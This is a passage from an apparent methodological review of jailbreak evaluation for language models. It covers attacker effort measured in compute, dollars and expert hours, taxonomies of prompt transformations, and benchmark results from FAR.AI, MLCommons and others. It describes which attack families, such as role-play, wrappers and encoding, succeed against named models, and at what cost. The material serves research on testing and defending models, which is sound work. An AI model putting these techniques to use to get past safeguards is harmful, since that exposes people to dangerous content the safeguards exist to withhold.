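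This omission matters most for the best-defended models. Timm and colleagues note that the success of static attacks tends to level off against such models, while adaptive attacks can be particularly effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks to counter each defence, more than 90% succeeded. A low success rate under static attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who can adapt.

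Static tests make it easier to compare models because every model receives the same prompts. A difference between two models cannot come from the attacker working harder on one. In an adaptive test, researchers have to set an equal budget for each target and report how much of it they used.

### Measuring effort in computation

Security engineers have long described a system's strength by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreaks by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A model with N parameters that processes L tokens uses approximately

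C ≈ 2NL

operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion to process 250 tokens. The total for an attack includes the target, any model that helps revise the prompt, and the judge. One step of a gradient-based attack costs the equivalent of about 130 short passes through the target before the target even writes its answer. A study that counts "steps" would treat this as equal to one query with a ready-made template.

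Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise an attack's effort as the average computation it has used per request by the time it has succeeded on half of the requests. They tested three kinds of attack on ten open models, allowing up to ten tries on each of 200 harmful requests. On one model without safety training, all three attacks eventually succeeded on every request, but the gradient-based attack used 59.3 trillion operations per request to reach the halfway point, while the template attack used 9.2 trillion.

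Measuring computation also changed what the tests showed about model size. The computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for the gradient-based attack between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), but only 2.8-fold for the templates. Some of each increase would occur even if the larger model were no better at refusing, because it needs more computation for every answer. The templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model within ten tries, compared with 99% for the smaller one. An attacker who could use either method would choose the templates, so the 20-fold increase offers little protection.

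An attack can also need far more compute than the alternatives and still need little in absolute terms. A full run of the gradient-based attack, the most compute-intensive of the three, took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or between one and three minutes per request, which would deter few attackers.

Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded an attack's cost as infinite if it never reached a 50% success rate. They gave this value to the gradient-based attack on one safety-trained model, which succeeded on 31% of requests in ten tries. The value means only that ten tries were not enough, and a longer test might have given a finite cost.

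FLOPs are most useful for measuring effort when the attacker runs the model. Someone attacking a hosted model pays the provider's price per token, and outsiders often don't know how many parameters the model has. FLOPs also leave out human work, which may be the largest part of the effort in a hand-written attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test closed commercial models or attacks adapted to a particular defence.

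### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In a test that FAR.AI published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues measured effort as the number of dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for a leading commercial model. They defined a universal jailbreak as one attack that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The high threshold excludes lucky successes and limits the count to attacks that could be reused.

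The team built its attacks by combining known techniques from a catalogue, with more than 100 million fully specified combinations, or variants, possible. A computer drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500 by judging what tends to work. Both sets covered the main kinds of technique about evenly, and the tester did not tailor the choices to any one model or domain.

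Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The team used three stages to reduce the number, and treated each pairing of a variant with a model and a domain separately:

1. Every variant faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants faced all 72 requests in the domain and had to succeed on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

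The small opening test removes most weak variants with few requests. If results on different requests are independent, a variant with a true success rate of 30% passes the first stage about 19% of the time, but would pass the second only about 3% of the time. The first stage also wrongly removes a variant with a true rate of 75% about 3% of the time. The final 72 requests include the 32 from the earlier stages, so the selection may slightly inflate the measured success rates of the variants that got through.

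The team ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning, the highest level available for each. It ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning in the first stage and would have used high reasoning for any variant that advanced. The lower setting gave these two models no advantage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
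|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated lower bound $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated lower bound $14,200 |

The expert set was half the size of the random set, so comparing raw counts understates the value of expertise. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a 12-fold difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%, about a 26-fold difference. A study that reported only the random search would have described a much less capable attacker.

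The team also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counted a request as answered if any of the ten responses succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests by this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the large counts for Grok and Gemini.

### What the dollar figures include

The $58 and $278 are averages, which the team calculated by dividing its spending on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found there. An attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who stops at the first confirmed success:

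cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds.

The model discounts near-duplicates, on the argument that ten minor variations on one idea expose less of a weakness than ten different ideas. It also includes the effort of checking that a jailbreak is reliable. The imagined attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. A sample of 103 is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a jailbreak that has the lower rate and an 80% chance of recognising one that has the higher rate.

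The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on whether the attacker uses a cheap opening test before the full check. For chemical requests to Grok 4.5, the estimate is $102 with the opening test and $719 if the attacker runs the full check on every candidate. For cyber requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are $581 and about $6,200. The estimate also depends on how cost is defined. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, while the model of an attacker who stops at one confirmed success gives $206 for the same domain.

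Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried in their cost model. This ranking is therefore better supported than the exact prices. The prices are all for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and are based on the charge for using the target model. They exclude the labour of building the tools and the expert's time.

### Why finding none gives a lower bound

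A search that finds nothing still limits how common successes can be. If a fraction r of all variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing n at random and finding none would be (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r ≈ 3/n.

If none of 1,000 variants succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, or about one success in every 333 variants. Timm and colleagues use this rule to calculate a minimum cost from a search that found no jailbreak. They are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists.

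The estimate bounds the average cost of a search, but a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who sampled 100 variants would have about a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The $14,200 figure is the same for both models and for biological requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the team also found no universal jailbreaks. It reflects the size of the search, so it is not a basis for ranking these cases.

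The bound applies only to attackers who search in the same way. Someone who uses a technique outside FAR.AI's catalogue, or who revises each attempt in response to the last, may succeed more often. The launch post calls the result "not a certificate of safety". Failing the test is more conclusive than passing it, because a single confirmed universal jailbreak proves that one exists.

The result is also specific to the models and versions FAR.AI tested in the summer of 2026. Gray Swan has since tested newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in November. For biological misuse, it reports that a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of getting past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't show whether either model would do better or worse than its predecessor in FAR.AI's test. A 2.9% rate could come from a few attacks that work on almost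 everything or from many that work occasionally, and only the former would count as universal jailbreaks.

### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures effort by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, finds that this time rose 40-fold for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, Davies described an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

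That record is consistent with FAR.AI's searches that found nothing. The two organisations tested different models, and AISI's specialists could spend hours on one target, whereas FAR.AI ran a fixed set of variants. Expert time includes effort that a query count doesn't measure, such as noticing a pattern in the refusals or thinking of an approach that isn't in any catalogue.

Hours are harder to compare between studies than queries or dollars, because the time depends on the specialists' skill, their tools and what they have learned from earlier models. It also depends on the subject of the requests. Davies reported 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A study should give a separate time for each subject and describe the people who did the work.

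Search times also vary widely. If a specialist has the same chance of success in every hour and a single search takes 7 hours, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 270. Readers therefore need to know how many searches a reported time is based on, and whether those include any that the specialists abandoned.

The hours a specialist spends also measure only the effort needed to discover a jailbreak. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without that skill or time. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. For a jailbreak already public, the relevant measure of effort is how long a newcomer takes to find and use it.

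## Describing and classifying prompt transformations

Researchers classify prompt transformations by type but don't agree on the types. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared 44 published schemes for classifying jailbreaks and related attacks, and counted 1,488 categories among them. The schemes include many of the same attacks but group them differently. Splitting a request into pieces for the model to rejoin counts as obfuscation in one scheme and as cognitive overload in another. Two papers that report a success rate for "obfuscation" may therefore have tested different attacks.

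### The main kinds of transformation

Eight broad kinds appear across the literature, under various names:

- Role-play and fictional framing give the model a character to play, or set the request inside a story, game or hypothetical case.
- Claimed authority and persuasion supply a reason to comply, such as a professional role, an emergency or an appeal to sympathy.
- Encoding and changes of language keep the meaning of the request but write it in a cipher, another script or a language that is rare in the model's training data.
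- Structured wrappers place the request inside code, a form or a data file, so that the model treats it as material to process or complete.
- Direct override tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions or safety rules, or forbids it to refuse.
- Small perturbations alter spelling, spacing or word choice while leaving the request readable.
- Machine-optimised strings are sequences of text, often meaningless to a person, that a program has found by searching for whatever makes compliance more likely.
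- Multi-turn approaches spread the request over several messages, often beginning with harmless ones.

All eight describe how the attacker makes a request, regardless of its content. Many older schemes sort attacks by the harm they cause. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, object that this puts very different techniques under one label. If an encoded request and a role-play request produce the same kind of harmful answer, a scheme based on harm can't show a developer which defence failed.

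### How the schemes divide them

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues devised the scheme that the industry consortium MLCommons uses for its jailbreak benchmark. It sorts attacks into four families. Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request, and encoding abuse changes how the text is represented or packaged. Overt carriers are open devices such as overrides and role-play, while composition and ordering covers attacks that depend on how the parts of a prompt fit together. Each family has two categories, and the eight categories are divided into seventeen specific types, called "leaves". Each attack is assigned to a single leaf by its dominant mechanism. The team drafted the scheme, tried to place attacks from publications and practitioners' reports in it, and revised it until each attack fitted one leaf and no leaf served as a catch-all.

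Researchers can use this scheme to count the categories and leaves a benchmark's attacks cover. The twelve attacks Maple and colleagues used in version 1.0 cover at least one leaf in each of the eight categories, but not all seventeen leaves. The scheme omits multi-turn attacks and attacks that switch language, so even covering every leaf would leave gaps.

One distinction in Maple and colleagues' classification is hard to apply. They want an attack's category to depend only on what an annotator can observe in the prompt, but they separate perturbations written by hand for one prompt from those generated automatically for reuse. A handwritten paraphrase and a machine-made one can be identical, so the annotator also needs to know where the text came from.

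FAR.AI sorts techniques by the part each plays in an attack. Timm and colleagues list 67 building blocks, which they call primitives. The 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work as attacks on their own. The 21 augmentations add elements such as a persona or a false claim of authority. The 17 transforms re-express content, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image. The 6 follow-ups are scripted messages to send after the model's first answer.

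FAR.AI's total exceeds 100 million variants mainly because each augmentation can be included or omitted independently. The 21 augmentations give 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, sets. Pairing each set with each of the 23 core strategies gives about 48 million combinations before any transform or follow-up is added. Timm and colleagues allow at most one transform per attack and discard combinations that don't fit together. Many of the remaining attacks differ from one another by a single component, so the total is a poor measure of how many distinct ideas the catalogue contains.

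In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) combined earlier classifications and refined the result using attacks from a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The 48 participants, from a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome, each had two hours to attack a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English, and they produced 1,364 conversations. The scheme has seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, goal conflict, and data poisoning. "Data poisoning" usually means corrupting a model's training data, but here it means filling the conversation with false premises, invented examples or requests that gradually become more harmful, which is a common kind of multi-turn attack.

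In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) test filters that should recognise a jailbreak whatever model they protect. The study uses 13 techniques in three categories: obfuscation of language and symbols, psychological manipulation, and semantic and structural manipulation. It excludes prompts found by searching against a particular target model, because they are fitted to that target. The researchers also reason that a filter should block a dangerous prompt whether or not it would have worked. They keep only the typical patterns of search-based attacks, such as an added meaningless string. Excluding the fitted prompts would be a serious omission in a test of a target model's own resistance, since they may be the ones most likely to succeed against it.

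*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 272 studies and sorts attacks first by the attacker's access and then by technique. A string found with gradients goes in the white-box half, even though anyone could later paste it into a chat window.

Damianakis and Psounis classify prompt injection techniques by which part of a prompt an attacker changes while still requesting the same thing. They identify six parts: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the answer. The six corresponding classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. In prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides instructions from an application or its user. Jailbreaks sent to a model that has no such instructions are outside the scope of the classification, but they use many of the same techniques.

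Damianakis and Psounis then used the six classes to compare the earlier schemes. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 matched at least one class. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text reached the model. No category required a seventh class, but this is limited evidence that six are enough, because Damianakis and Psounis also decided which categories described something else and could have counted a category that fit none of the six classes among them.

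They also tested whether the classes correspond to patterns in the text. A language model converted 4,663 attack templates into numerical representations of how each was constructed, and a program grouped similar ones without seeing any labels. The groups' agreement with the technique labels was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by source benchmark gave 0.40. Templates from different benchmarks almost never fell into the same group, even when they used identical techniques. Much of the agreement may therefore come from each benchmark's habitual wording.

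The schemes can differ widely in how they treat machine-optimised strings. MLCommons classes them as perturbations, Damianakis and Psounis usually class them as obfuscation, and Hong and colleagues class them as white-box optimisation when the search uses the model's internals. Giarrusso and colleagues put attacks that relied mainly on such strings in a separate category outside their seven families. Timm and colleagues exclude any method that searches against the target.

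### Filing one attack under six schemes

All six schemes include both giving the model a persona and encoding the request, but the category for a prompt that combines the two techniques differs between schemes.

| Scheme | The persona | The encoding | The whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons (Maple and colleagues) | Overt carriers | Encoding abuse | One leaf, for the dominant technique; no place if neither clearly dominates |
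| FAR.AI (Timm and colleagues) | A core strategy if it carries the request, otherwise an augmentation | A transform | One composite that lists every piece |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation and fiction | Encoding and obfuscation | Both labels |
| BELLS-O (Waibl and colleagues) | Psychological manipulation | Obfuscation of language and symbols | No entry of its own; the dataset applies one technique per prompt |
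| Hong and colleagues | Exploiting a behavioural weakness, here the model's readiness to play roles | Obfuscation and encoding | Every label that applies |
| PIAtlas (Damianakis and Psounis) | Scenario framing | Obfuscation | Both classes, usually with instruction manipulation as a third |

The MLCommons rule requires the most judgement here. An annotator might call the persona dominant because it sets up the whole exchange, or the encoding because it hides the request. Researchers could test each technique alone to see which contributes more, but the answer might differ between target models, and the label would then describe a prompt paired with a particular model. The current version of the scheme excludes prompts without a clearly dominant mechanism and leaves them for later extensions.

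The hard part of applying the FAR.AI scheme is deciding whether the persona conveys the request. If the persona only sets the tone, the attack still needs a core strategy, because a persona and an encoding alone don't make a complete attack.

### One label or several

If each attack has one label, the category totals add up to the number of attacks, and a benchmark can sample evenly from each category. Maple and colleagues add that putting a prompt in two categories would inflate the coverage figures and make successive versions of a benchmark harder to compare. With seventeen lowest-level categories, a benchmark has seventeen types of attack to cover. If every possible combination of those categories were a separate type, there would be 2¹⁷ − 1, or 131,071, types, and no benchmark could cover them.

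Hong and colleagues give a method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. They contrast this with the survey by Xu and colleagues, which classifies overlapping methods by their dominant mechanism. If the persona-and-encoding attack counts only as role-play, a developer who wants to know how well a model resists encoding won't see the attack's successes in the encoding results.

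Labelling each prompt with a single technique loses more information the more often attackers combine techniques. Only 38.3% of the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled belonged to a single class. However, 99.2% of templates included instruction manipulation, which in its simplest form is just a command, so a template that combines it with one other class may still have an obvious main technique. A single label is more clearly a problem for the 23% of templates with three or more classes, because these combine at least two techniques besides instruction manipulation.

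Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 entries from a public contest in which people repeatedly tried to get past a simulated email assistant's defences. Adding up the share of templates in each class gives an average of about 3.3 classes per contest entry, compared with 1.9 per benchmark template. Most contest entries failed, so these figures show what persistent attackers try, which may differ from what works. The difference suggests that single labels lose the most information about the attackers developers have most reason to worry about.

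Giving a conversation several labels also makes results harder to interpret. Giarrusso and colleagues sort 1,364 conversations into seven families, which have 2,296 entries in total. The 185 successful conversations account for 311 of those entries. A successful conversation that combined role-play with an override counts as a success for both families, even if one of them contributed nothing. A family's success rate therefore reflects the effects of any other techniques used in the same conversations.

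A study can keep the advantages of both systems by listing every component of an attack and naming one as the primary label for counting. The full list also lets other researchers reclassify the attack under a different scheme.

Both systems require annotators to agree. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to assign labels and compared 300 of them with labels from the first author, who had not seen the model's. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is complete agreement. The model could therefore follow the first author's reading of the rules, but the comparison doesn't show whether people who had no part in designing the scheme would apply it the same way.

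### Why a changed request can succeed

Classifying the change to a prompt does not explain why the model then complies. In 2023, Wei and colleagues identified two weaknesses in safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and many later classification schemes build on them.

An attacker can exploit competing objectives by writing a prompt in which refusing would break an instruction or interrupt a pattern, for example by setting strict rules for the form of the answer. Exploiting mismatched generalisation requires a form of input that the model can read but in which it has not learned to refuse. This rules out encodings the model can't read and widely used languages in which the developer has also trained refusals. More capable models can read more forms, so their safety training has more to cover.

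Later results fit the idea that a transformation works only if the model can understand it. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that a low success rate can mean the model failed to carry out the transformed request, rather than recognised and refused it. A more capable successor might understand the same prompt and comply. Giarrusso and colleagues found that encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of their seven families on a fairly small model. This is consistent with the same idea but could have other causes.

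Other researchers have used the two weaknesses to classify attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues link their encoding family to mismatched generalisation and their goal-conflict family to competing objectives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both weaknesses and adds a third, lack of robustness, as well as a category for attacks that exploit more than one. The persona-and-encoding attack would probably belong in this mixed category. Classifying attacks by these weaknesses does not test whether the weaknesses explain why the attacks work. Wei and colleagues collected stronger evidence by changing the supposedly active part of an attack and checking whether the effect disappeared.

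The idea of competing objectives is also very broad, since almost any successful persuasion could count as a conflict between helpfulness and safety. The label may therefore add little to the observation that the model complied. Damianakis and Psounis offer more specific causes. They attribute the effect of persuasion partly to a susceptibility to social pressure that models pick up from human writing. For text that imitates a trusted source, they point to the trust in conversational formatting that models acquire in later training. In their comparison of schemes, the one by Wei and colleagues has no counterpart to this kind of imitation.

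Neither weakness explains a failure in a filter outside the model. Timm and colleagues say a transform might work because the model had less safety training on that form, or because the form gets past an external safeguard. For example, an encoded request could get past a filter that checks only plain text, even if the model would have refused the request.

In a survey of jailbreak attacks, Zhou, Sun and Meng object more generally that existing taxonomies describe methods of manipulation and neglect the underlying mechanisms. Part of the disagreement is over the word "mechanism". MLCommons uses it to mean how the attacker manipulates the prompt, whereas Zhou and colleagues use it to mean the weakness that makes the manipulation work. Hong and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by keeping separate taxonomies for attack techniques and model vulnerabilities, so a study can report what the attacker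 did without claiming to know why it worked.

### Checking that the goal stayed the same

A study that compares plain and transformed requests assumes that both ask for the same thing. If the transformation makes the request milder, the model may comply without any failure of its safeguards. If it garbles the request, a harmless answer may look like resistance.

The risk of changing a prompt's goal depends on the kind of transformation. Researchers can decode a prompt in a standard encoding and compare it with the original word for word, but they can't reverse a paraphrase or a fictional setting in the same way. A request for a story in which a character commits a crime may ask for much less than a request for instructions, so someone has to judge whether the transformed prompt has the same goal as the original.

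Translation can also fail. When Waibl and colleagues translated 720 base requests into languages that are rare in training data, 74 of them (about 10%) still failed a quality check after five attempts. The translating model was weak in these languages, which is also why such translations can work as jailbreaks. When Waibl and colleagues had a model paraphrase harmful answers for another dataset, the meaning occasionally shifted and some answers lost the hedges that had softened them, so rewriting can make text more harmful as well as less harmful.

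The MLCommons benchmark keeps the harmful goal the same in the plain and transformed versions of a prompt. To make this easier, its reviewers preferred base requests that were short, direct and grammatically clear. The team replaced prompts that had invalid or incomplete transformations with valid ones from a different attack in the same category.

Removing failed transformations gives a fairer test of the target model, but it makes the attack look more effective. Suppose a method garbles 20 of 100 requests and succeeds on 40 of the remaining 80. Its success rate is 50% among valid prompts and 40% among all the original requests. A study should report how many prompts failed the check and which success rate it uses. If it replaces the failed prompts with prompts from another attack, as MLCommons does, the results for a category also come from a slightly different mixture of attacks than the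 study's design suggests.

### What a description should contain

Another researcher can't tell what a study tested from a category name alone. Timm and colleagues, for example, usually adapt published techniques instead of copying the prompts, because providers often block widely circulated wording. Two studies of the same technique may therefore use quite different prompts. Readers should be able to answer four questions from a paper's description of a technique, which is possible without printing the prompts.

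1. What changed? The description should name every component, the part of the input that each one affected, and whether all requests received the same change.
2. Did the goal stay the same? It should say who checked, how, and how many prompts failed.
3. Did a model do any of the rewriting, and if so, which one? Hong and colleagues found that an attack's success varies with the model that helps to write it.
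4. Did the person or program that wrote or selected the prompts see the target's answers?

The last two questions are separate, since a model can rewrite a request without feedback and a person can revise one after each refusal. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) classifies the same attacks both by the form in which the request is presented and by how the attacker produced the prompt. The second classification has four types: building the prompt once, sampling independent variants, keeping an internal state during the search, and using the target's feedback. The type that did best against GPT-4 did not do best against GPT-5.1.

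Feedback can also enter a study by accident. For version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues compared several configurations of each attack on three development models and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. They meant the final test to exclude any model that had helped create or tune the attacks. After collecting the results, they found that a small Qwen2.5 model was both a development model and a target, and that one attack had used it to write prompts. They kept the model in the results and warned that its measured loss of safety under attack may be overstated. Readers could assess the problem only because the team had recorded which models it used at each step.

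A full description of the persona-and-encoding attack could be quite short. In an invented study, it might read as follows:

The researchers used the same persona in the system prompt and the same encoding of the base request in the user prompt for all 100 requests. A person wrote the persona, and a program encoded the requests. Two reviewers decoded every prompt and confirmed that the request was unchanged. The researchers chose the persona by testing five candidates on an open-weight model other than the target, and made no changes after they began testing the target.

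With this information, a reader could classify the attack under any of the six schemes. The reader could also see that the attack was static and that the researchers had selected part of it on a source model.

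## Measuring whether a transformation worked

Researchers use a paired test to separate the effect of a transformation from failures that would have happened anyway. They send each base request to the target model both plain and transformed, then compare the responses. They keep the model version, system prompt, temperature, number of tries and judge the same, so the transformation is the only planned difference.

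### The resilience gap

Maple and colleagues use this design in the MLCommons benchmark. They send every prompt in a fresh conversation with the same generation settings, and summarise the effect of the attacks as the resilience gap:

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack).

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of responses that the judge labels safe. A model that responds safely to 90% of plain requests and 75% of transformed ones has a resilience gap of 15 percentage points. A negative gap means the model responded safely more often to transformed requests than to plain ones.

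The gap is a net figure, so it can hide changes in both directions. Suppose a team sends 100 requests in both forms and gets these results:

| | Safe when transformed | Unsafe when transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe when plain | 78 | 12 |
| Unsafe when plain | 8 | 2 |

The safe-response rate falls from 90% to 86%. But the transformation leads the model to respond unsafely to 12 requests it had handled safely, and to respond safely to eight that had worked for the attacker in plain form. An attacker who tries both versions gets unsafe responses to 22 requests. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. Sending the plain requests a second time would show how many responses change without any transformation.

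A paired test of a hosted service can also miss an attack that defeats one layer of protection. In Timm and colleagues' runs without jailbreaks, the API for Claude Fable 5 rejected every plain request before the model wrote anything. For biological requests, the APIs for all four models rejected between 80.6% and 100%. If a transformed request gets past such a filter and the model then refuses it, the filter's rejection of the plain request and the model's refusal both count as safe, so the gap stays at zero.

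The baseline also depends on whether the requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests for which an earlier study had reported baseline success rates of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, and of 80% or more in some categories. Many of the requests were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering such questions doesn't make a model unsafe, and a transformation can't raise the success rate much if the model already answers them. Timm and colleagues checked their 360 requests by asking each of the four models to classify them as harmful or safe. When blocked queries were counted as "harmful", the models classified the request as harmful in all but one of the 1,440 cases.

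### What the MLCommons benchmark found

Maple and colleagues tried twelve attacks on the benchmark's eight open-weight models, using 264 base requests. They analysed only eleven of the attacks because their judge could not properly handle the other one. Unsafe responses rose on average from 11.08% to 18.65%, but results varied widely between attacks.

| Kind of prompt | Unsafe responses, averaged over models |
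|---|---|
| Plain requests | 11.08% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and two classes of perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% |

Role-play and wrappers raised the unsafe rate by more than 20 points, while the classes in the last row raised it by one to four. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when they give the model a legitimate-seeming frame or a structure to fill in than when they change only the surface of the request. The evidence for this is weak because the twelve attacks are spread over eight classes. With only one or two attacks per class, the figure for a class may reflect how well one particular attack was made.

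The results also differ by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Plain | Under attack | Resilience gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

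The models gave unsafe responses to plain requests much less often for violent crime than for sexual content, but the attacks removed almost all of that difference. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks have the most refusals to overcome on the subjects that models refuse most reliably. A low unsafe rate in an ordinary safety test was therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack. However, the baselines for single types of harm are imprecise, because each rests on 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models). The 1.56% baseline for violent crimes represents three unsafe responses.

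The way the team chose its requests also affects the baseline. It screened about 12,000 candidates on twelve models and kept only those to which at least two models had responded unsafely. Among these, it preferred requests that most of the models had handled safely, and two reviewers made the final choice. This gives the attacks some refusals to overcome and some assurance that the requests can produce harmful answers. But it means 11.08% is not an estimate of how often these models answer harmful requests in general. The team also screened with its automated judge, so a request could qualify because the judge had mistaken safe responses for unsafe ones.

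The average gap of 7.57 points doesn't describe a typical model either. The three smaller models averaged about 21 points, so if all eight count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero.

### Models that appeared safer under attack

The three larger models with negative gaps were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's results can't show which of several possible explanations for these gaps is right, but further tests could, mostly by applying the same transformations to harmless questions.

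| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model did not understand the transformed request | It also gives confused answers to harmless questions transformed in the same way |
| The model refused because the prompt looked like a jailbreak | It refuses harmless questions transformed in the same way |
| The model recognised the harmful request inside the prompt | It answers the transformed harmless questions and refuses the harmful ones |
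| The judge could not read a disguised answer | People who decode the answers find harmful content in them |
| Chance | The gap disappears with more requests or repeated runs |

Failure to understand the prompts does not explain the negative gaps well in general, although it is a natural explanation for encoded requests. The smaller models should have had the most trouble understanding the prompts, yet they had the largest positive gaps.

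Maple and colleagues note that developers may train models to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. This protects against known attacks, and it might not inconvenience ordinary users much, since few of them write such prompts. But it may not protect against an attack that looks different. In future versions, MLCommons may test separately whether models refuse because of the form of a prompt or the request inside it.

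A negative gap is weak evidence that a model resists attacks in general. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a negative gap on the MLCommons benchmark and may have resisted the attacks in that set, but the public jailbreak in FAR.AI's stress test succeeded against it almost every time. Timm and colleagues also used a jailbroken copy of the model to draft the harmful requests for their study.

Small gaps in either direction may also be noise. Each model's baseline comes from 264 responses, and a rate of 11% from a random sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of nearly four points. The gap for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B was 3.3 points, which is too small to be sure the attacks had any effect.

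### What counts as a success

Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce an attack's originally published success rate. One reason they give is that studies define success differently. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful purpose of the request.

| Response | No refusal wording | Relevant answer | Usable harmful content |
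|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then discusses something else | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Gives a general overview that anyone could find | Success | Success | Failure |
| Apologises, then gives complete instructions | Failure | Success | Success |
| Gives detailed instructions that do not work | Success | Success | Failure, if the judge can tell |

Early studies often searched responses for stock refusal phrases. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but the third row shows that it can miss successful attacks as well as count failed ones as successes. In 2024 Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark that also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. According to Maple and colleagues, they argued that yes-or-no measures overrate attacks that avoid a refusal but produce little of use to an attacker.

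Newer studies follow the same idea but combine their criteria differently. The MLCommons judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry it out. For most types of harm, a response violates the standard if either score is 2. FAR.AI's judge scores compliance, relevance to the request, and the share of expected harmful details that the response contains. A response counts as a successful jailbreak only if it passes all three thresholds. A response that praises an attack without explaining how to carry it out would be a violation for MLCommons but a failed jailbreak for FAR.AI, so the two organisations' success rates would differ even for the same model and prompts.

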